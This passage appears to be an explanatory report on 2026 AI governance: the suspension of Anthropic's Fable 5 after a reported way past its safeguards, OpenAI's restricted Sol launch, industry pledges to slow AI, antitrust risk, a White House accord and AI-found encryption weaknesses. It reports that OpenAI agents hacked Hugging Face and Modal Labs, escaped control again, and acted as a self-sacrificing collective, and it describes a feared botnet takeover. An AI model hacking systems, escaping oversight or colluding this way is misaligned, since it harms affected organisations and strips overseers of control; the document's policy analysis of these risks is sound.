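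Rozenshtein considered the authority at least plausible, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls the authority "novel and uncertain". These doubts made little difference in June, because a government that can act by letter can get what it wants before a judge decides whether the order is legal. In March, Anthropic had waited seventeen days for an injunction against the Pentagon, which was quick for a court but almost as long as the whole export order lasted.

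### The case for the order

Officials had a credible report that people could get past the safeguards on a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* explains why a sweeping suspension could be the conservative response, because the government stops the possible harm first and settles the technical dispute later. Customers can recover from a few weeks without a model more easily than a hospital can recover from a successful attack. The government also acted within days, much faster than it had on the physicists' warning in 1939.

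If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model when officials asked, so the order gave the government more than the request had. The company had already judged the model safe enough to sell, so it had a commercial interest in rejecting the complaint and its own judgement to defend. That makes a second judgement from someone without those interests valuable.

Officials may also have known things that Anthropic didn't. According to Semafor, they worried that a company with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider, had close links to China. Intelligence agencies are much better placed than an AI developer to assess such links.

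But the improvement in safety was probably modest. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, Lutnick cleared Fable 5 in less than three weeks, mainly because of one new classifier and some promises, which suggests that the problem was fairly narrow rather than the "operability of a cyber weapon" that Sacks described.

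The reporting duties and earlier access may matter more in the long run, because they apply to future models. But they weren't entirely new. For nearly two years, Anthropic had worked with the government to test models before release, and some of its commitments continued that work.

### The case against it

Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, which the public saw only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Officials and people close to the talks gave reasons in private, but each required a different response. If the problem was the way past Fable 5's safeguards, the developer needed a better classifier. If the government wanted the models locked down for a few weeks while it strengthened its own defences, the developer had to wait. If the concern was China, the developer had to choose its partners more strictly. A developer that wanted to comply couldn't be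 sure which of these problems it had to solve.

Commerce also didn't follow a settled procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other department had to approve the letter. By contrast, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision. He said the government had assessed the risks itself, and he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body responsible for such assessments. If Anthropic has described that centre's opinion of the original safeguards correctly, it's unclear what in the assessment justified the order.

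Kessler also said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route in the June executive order, which makes that route much less voluntary. The warning doesn't fit Anthropic's case well, because the company had shown the government its model before release and still received the letter.

Anthropic's main technical objection was to the standard that one narrow weakness justifies a recall. No developer can yet build safeguards that nobody can get around, so this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, is just as pessimistic about technical fixes. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, written for the Center for Strategic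 and International Studies, a Washington research institute, he says experience has never produced a permanent, foolproof one.

Lutnick let Fable 5 return even though Anthropic still said that people would probably find new ways past its safeguards. He therefore didn't require perfect safeguards, which no developer could have provided, including Anthropic on June 30. His standard was whether the Commerce Department was satisfied. A developer can meet that standard but can't know in advance what it requires, and a different secretary might apply it differently.

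Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had written much the same in an essay days before the letter arrived, and had asked for outside assessments and protection against political favouritism. He proposed legislation along these lines later in the year. The position is consistent, though a company can more easily support such a power before officials have it than while they are using one against the company.

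The critics are right about procedure. The government could have suspended the models on June 12 and published a summary of its reasons the following week, with the conditions for lifting the order and a deadline for reviewing it. This would not have delayed the suspension. Urgency justified a quick decision by Lutnick, as it justified Anthropic's quick choice of partners in April, but it did not justify leaving everyone else to guess the criteria in either case.

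### A line drawn by nationality

The letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from working on its safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A weakness in the safeguards is equally useful to attackers of any nationality, and the order stopped American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality.

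The order also didn't separate dangerous models from safe ones. Foreigners could still use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which according to Anthropic could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which they were using to protect their software, although the report was about the safeguards on Fable 5. The government may have included Mythos 5 because it was worried about China, but a worry about one partner hardly explains a ban on every foreigner.

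The line followed from the law available to officials. Export controls regulate what foreigners receive, and Congress had given the Commerce Department no general power to keep a dangerous model from Americans. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, for instance when inspectors can track machines by serial number. A model on a company's own servers does have a chokepoint, since the company can switch it off within hours. But a licence is meant to let some people use the model while stopping others, and that is difficult.

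The partial easing on June 26 made access to Mythos 5 depend on the user's organisation instead of the user's nationality. A foreigner employed by an approved American organisation could use the model, but a foreign organisation couldn't, even if it belonged to Glasswing. This was easier to enforce, because Anthropic had to identify about a hundred customers instead of checking every user's nationality.

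### OpenAI and GPT-5.6 Sol

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, to a small group of partners. OpenAI had planned a general release, but the government asked it to start with a limited preview. OpenAI also shared the partners' names with officials. About 20 partners got access, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved customers one by one, and calls this the first American launch of a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

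OpenAI had judged that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that its hacking ability was below the company's own critical threshold. OpenAI accepted the delay as the fastest way to a broader release. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad.

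Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. No public document shows that the government ordered OpenAI to do so. It may not have needed to, because a request would have been hard to refuse two weeks after the government shut down Anthropic's product.

Hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation for the export order, because officials also restricted OpenAI's next release. There was some reason to suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, whose department was still fighting the company in court, had publicly celebrated the order, and officials had reportedly not planned to impose similar controls on comparable models. The two companies may have received different treatment partly because OpenAI agreed when officials asked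 and Anthropic, by the officials' account, did not.

The restriction on Sol was short. By mid-July the model was competing for ordinary subscribers, and Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscription plans to that competition. Within a month of the order, both companies were again selling their best public models as widely as they could.

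### What customers and allies concluded

Businesses learned that they could lose a model overnight through no fault of their own. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," one person told Axios (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research organisation, expected customers to see the same risk in future models from OpenAI and Google. The sensible precaution is to keep a second supplier, but another American company would give a foreign customer little protection against decisions made in Washington.

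Foreign governments had even less say than Anthropic. European officials and other American allies told Semafor they were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. The partial easing made this worse for a while, because it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations but gave allies no date for getting it back. Only weeks before, these allies had been asking Anthropic for access, and now they also had to consider whether the US government would let them keep it.

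Reinsch describes the choice as a dilemma that export officials have faced for decades. Controlling too little lets military technology reach hostile states, while controlling too much cuts the revenue American companies need for their next products and pushes buyers towards foreign alternatives, which may be worse at first but improve as people pay for them. He says this happened with night vision equipment, communications satellites, encryption and semiconductors. He thinks both camps in the debate are wrong, because strict controls stimulate competitors and generous exports end up in China and Russia. His preferred answer is to "run faster", which is reasonable advice for an industry but doesn't help an official decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

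Too much control does more harm with AI than it did with night vision goggles. A customer who leaves Fable 5 for an open Chinese model moves to a system whose safeguards anyone can remove. Lutnick could get Fable 5 switched off in an evening because it ran on servers an American company controlled. Neither he nor the Chinese government could do the same to an open model that people had already downloaded.

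## The companies' plans to slow down, and their requests for law

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that the industry should develop AI more slowly. If the companies could do this by themselves, governments would have less reason to issue orders like the one that shut down Fable 5. But a company that slows down has to keep to its decision even if its staff, investors and competitors want something else. In November 2023, OpenAI's board made a decision that its staff and investors opposed, and it lasted five days.

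### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was powerful. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board kept control when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, not to the shareholders. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

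On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave hardly any details, even to the staff. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

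OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them. But keeping him out would have left them in charge of a company with almost no staff. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued much the same work there.

The dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous AI. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the directors acted within their powers, but that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Directors who could point to a particular dangerous system, and who explained themselves, might keep the support of more of the staff. But people who disagreed could still leave and build the system elsewhere.

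In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. So a few people still have the legal power to stop OpenAI. But investors' returns are no longer capped, so they would lose more from a long halt.

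### From the staff letter to Amodei's plan

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. After OpenAI revealed this on July 21, 2026, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By early August it had 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever, who now runs his own company, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

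OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter suggests that staff, who had forced OpenAI's board to back down in 2023, might now support restraint. But they were asking for a slowdown that would apply to every developer, so their own employer wouldn't fall behind its competitors. It's much less clear that they would support a slowdown at their own company alone.

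Dario Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued, first, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

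He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show these problems clearly enough for researchers to study them. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could therefore greatly reduce the danger, provided developers used the time for alignment research.

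His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

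Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported the call. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). But Anthropic had committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets outsiders watch what the company does but does not slow it down, and that every step that would slow it depended on somebody else.

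Anthropic had given a respectable reason for this in June, when it argued that stopping alone would change who was in the lead without giving the world a way to decide what should happen next. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But every developer could sincerely say this and still not slow down, because each would be waiting for the others.

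### What the companies did on their own

OpenAI has already held back in some ways. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused parts of its training for about two weeks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in September while the company built new safeguards. Later that month its agents escaped again, and Fortune reported a second pause. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. These decisions mostly followed accidents, so they are better evidence that OpenAI will slow down after an accident than that it will do so in advance.

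Anthropic's largest step, which didn't follow an accident, was to delay pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei announced the delay on November 30. He wanted the time for better security and alignment, and said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. It now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

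Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes what Anthropic gave up, but six weeks is less impressive as a slowdown in AI development. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year in which all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. Progress didn't actually stop, because the company could keep improving its existing models.

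The sharpest criticism, in *Same Song, New Ticker* on the software blog Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay, of "more than a month", in its share prospectus of October 26. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

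The prospectus makes the delay more credible, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, because a company that lies to investors in one can face legal consequences. The criticism that the delay is hard to check is stronger. Embedded evaluators are supposed to do this checking, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator with full access could easily confirm when a training run began, but would find it harder to confirm that 14 days of supposed safety work included no research that also made the next model more capable.

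Anthropic's rivals did not match its delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. This shows how little one company's delay constrains the others, though it doesn't show that Google was careless.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

The companies could agree to slow down together, but American law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without considering any justification, and these include agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause has this form because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

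Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of American engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members because, it argued, price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, and the engineers couldn't decide otherwise for their own industry. A court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But even if a company's lawyers expect to win, they have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

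The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. The risk is highest if the companies sign a pact. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, a court has no agreement to condemn. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

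Rivals won't trust a pact to pause without firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff could use each of these as evidence of an illegal agreement. Szilard didn't have this problem in 1939 because the physicists weren't selling anything.

Amodei anticipated the difficulty and asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

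On September 18 four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, seeking triple damages and an order forbidding the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' posts were the acceptance, and they treat his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew what they were doing.

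The case looks weak on the public evidence. Saying that an industry should slow down is different from agreeing to do it, and none of the posts specified which company would delay a model or for how long. The companies also kept releasing better models, so it's hard to see what the subscribers lost. But nobody outside the companies knows what they discussed in the weeks of talks that Lehane described. If the case lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal messages, those could matter far more than the essay. Using Amodei's request as evidence could also discourage other companies from asking whether cooperation is legal.

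The plaintiffs don't oppose safety rules, and they accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. His complaint is about who decides, and in that respect it resembles Schneier and Lie's objection to Anthropic's choice of who got Mythos.

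Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, but he thinks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the antitrust laws, should explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason.

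Guidance would help, but unlike a statute, it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Antitrust law is a serious problem for the view that a small group should act without the state. A company can legally decide to hold back on its own, but that achieves little if its rivals continue. It could achieve a lot more by acting together with them, but they may need the state's permission.

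### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the title doesn't refer specifically to AI that outperforms humans.

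The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and should keep it from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

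Banks and other large firms already use similar layers, and the arrangement could catch a company that neglects its own rules. But the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. It also doesn't limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding". Earlier that day he had said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026). The same article quotes the accord as saying that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws "over time".

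The board committee is the part of the accord that most resembles OpenAI in 2023. If the committee receives an alarming report, it will need the power to stop the company and some way to keep staff and investors from reversing its decision. The accord asks the committee to ensure that the company fixes problems, but gives it no outside authority to call on.

On October 4 Trump announced a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Trump's announcement didn't explain what authority the group would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton said the group would look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. Clayton, who used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared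 the group's work to finance, where regulators and companies worked together to develop ways to measure risk.

The task force met for the first time on October 15 and has a term of 120 days. One of Michael's jobs is to create a way for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways past their safeguards, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Such a warning system is sensible, but Michael is an awkward choice to receive the warnings. He wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company is still in litigation with him over that label. Companies are more likely to report their failures promptly if they don't expect the recipient to use the reports against them.

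Ferguson, who heads an agency that enforces antitrust law, is helping to oversee the companies' cooperation. That probably makes a federal case over their standards meetings less likely. But other plaintiffs could still sue, and the accord can't amend the Sherman Act.

The accord later gained deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and would aim to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines make it easier to notice which companies have done nothing, but a company that misses them will not be breaking the law.

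### The laws on offer

Amodei had already written in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the day he announced Anthropic's delay, he outlined five elements of a law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a way to pace the frontier. The testing would fall to government agencies or to organisations they license. Several of the proposals extend something Anthropic already does voluntarily:

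| Measure | What Anthropic does voluntarily | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | It has begun working with embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives evaluators access like that of employees |
| Wait before a new frontier model helps build the next | 14 days, with safety work exempt | 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend |
| Holding a model back | It delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and put general frontier releases on hold | The government blocks training or release above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match |

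The waiting period is meant to stop a loop in which each model quickly produces a better one before anyone has studied it. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He says AI can't yet build its own successor without people, but may be able to soon. A fixed number of days is easier to enforce than a judgement about safety, although someone still has to define what counts as a new model and what counts as helping with capabilities research.

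The last measure most affects who decides, because a developer could finish a model, believe it safe and still have to wait for an official to agree. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted a federal law only for its own protection would not choose these terms.

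The blogger thezvi, who largely supports the proposals, worries that they are too weak, because a developer can write a risk assessment that satisfies the law without revealing much, and a mandatory test achieves little unless failing it has consequences. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries instead about the regulators' power. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but ignores how to align the regulators who could switch it off.

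Le Pogam's worry should be taken seriously after the June export order, when officials stopped two models without publishing their reasons. But officials already have that power in practice, and use it through letters and private requests. A statute could restrain them more than the present arrangement does by requiring them to publish criteria, meet deadlines and defend their decisions in court. It wouldn't help if an administration ignored it, which is a reason for Congress to give the testing body some independence from the White House.

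Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His own speed limit raises the same problem on a smaller scale. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. If the waiting period delayed each generation of models by the full 60 to 90 days, that lead would disappear after two to six generations. The actual delay would be shorter, since people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips to keep China from catching up. Still, a waiting period that applies only in the United States can't continue indefinitely unless China adopts one too or its developers stay well behind.

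Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress.

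A ban has one advantage over a power to block models case by case. Congress decides in advance, so no official can grant permission to a favoured company or withhold it from one that has criticised the president. Whether the ban works depends on its list of precursor traits. A list that is too broad would outlaw useful systems that people already rely on, while one that is too narrow would let a developer approach superintelligence legally. A ban also gives up the benefits of a superintelligence that might turn out to be safe. Amodei would oppose it mainly for that reason, while Yudkowsky would gladly accept the loss.

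Neither approach has become law, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*.

### Regulatory capture, and smaller and open developers

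David Sacks made the best-known objection to the companies' requests for law. In October 2025, as Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules written or enforced in its own interest. Sacks argues that Anthropic is frightening the government into rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily follow them, which would eliminate start-ups and open models.

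Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. He called a regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

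Albergotti, a longtime technology journalist, thinks that Clark and Amodei mean what they say. He is probably right, but a sincere person can still support a rule that happens to help their company, so it matters more whom the rules would burden. In a reply on X, archived in The Code, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors. He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and limits on pace that leave companies free to catch up.

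This is a good answer for most start-ups, because a law of this kind would hardly affect a company that builds products on somebody else's model or trains a modest one of its own. It is a weaker answer for a company trying to become the next Anthropic, which would face the rules just as it became a real competitor. Le Pogam says that rules for companies that can afford armies of lawyers let the incumbents keep new competitors out. But a compliance department costs little compared with the billions it takes to train a frontier model, and that expense already keeps nearly everyone out. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants in San Francisco. The city regulates them heavily, and large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but it still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

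A speed limit also hurts the leading company most, at least at first, because that company has the most to gain from letting its newest model build the next one. But it could benefit the leading companies as a group. If they all have to wait, each can spend less on the race without falling behind the others, which is why antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors on output. This is a reason for Congress or an independent agency, rather than the companies, to set the waiting period.

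Developers of open models have a stronger complaint. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights, and Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them. But a rule that allows release only if safeguards keep up with capabilities is much harder for an open model to meet, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Above the threshold, such a rule could amount to a ban on publishing weights, even without mentioning them. Publication is also the one choice that nobody can reverse, so the stricter treatment may be justified. Sacks would then be right that the most powerful models would stay on the servers of a few companies. Lawmakers who accept that for safety reasons need some other way to prevent those companies from abusing their position.

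### Companies that need to please shareholders

Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and its shares began trading on November 19, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. An essay published by Common Dreams before the offering argued that Congress should first require a federal licence for frontier developers, with an enforceable power to pause training that no supply contract could override. It warned that once ordinary people's pension funds hold the shares, millions of investors will have a reason to oppose any slowdown.

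Anthropic's shares, however, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Index fund managers had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the news, but they evidently didn't mind it much. A reputation for safety may help sell AI to banks and hospitals. Investors had also known about the six-week delay since October, and it did not stop the company from selling its existing products.

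No AI company has tried a pause as long as a year. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, and about 80% of that, roughly $414 billion, is non-cancellable. It would owe that money even if it delayed its next model for safety reasons, though it could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

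## The encryption weaknesses of December 2026: two companies report to one government

On December 5, 2026, five days after Anthropic announced the delay to its next model, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. In April, Anthropic had decided for itself who would get access to Mythos and the flaws it could find. This time, both companies went to the US government first and consulted it on what to tell everyone else and when.

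### What the companies found

Encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to undo. Gongora's *Digital security* gives the example of multiplying two very large prime numbers, which is far easier than working out which two primes produced the result. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, depends on that difficulty, and elliptic curve cryptography depends on a different problem of the same kind. These systems keep messages secret and let a phone check that it is really talking to the bank. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer, one that calculates using quantum mechanics, could solve such problems quickly. Nobody has built one that powerful, but the US standards agency NIST has already issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

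These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, unlike the software flaws that Mythos found, and "have always existed", according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published. The companies said that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They didn't name any algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

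An encryption method can have a real weakness that doesn't let anyone read a message. With the best published method, breaking RSA with the common 2,048-bit key takes roughly $2^{112}$ steps on an ordinary computer. If somebody found a method a thousand times faster, it would still take about $2^{102}$ steps (five followed by thirty zeros), which no existing computer could finish in a lifetime. But cryptographers would have learned that the problem was easier than they had thought, and the next improvement might be larger.

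Outsiders have received different hints about how serious the discovery is. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had been briefed, told a questioner to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that the Financial Times' sources said 2,048-bit RSA was not at urgent risk. Both could be right, since Prince was advising people on what to replace and the sources were describing what an attacker could do now.

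### The lattice papers

The weaknesses are easy to confuse with work that Anthropic published on November 30. Its unreleased models helped produce four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of finding certain points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. Two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices. Anthropic found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematics behind them and said it was somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. An independent panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising the current standards, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

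The companies say the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to these papers. But the government did not name an algorithm in its December 2 warnings, so MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* and other early coverage connected the weaknesses to the papers. That guess was natural but potentially harmful, because a company that thought the new standards were flawed might have delayed adopting them and kept using the older systems, which have the newly found weaknesses.

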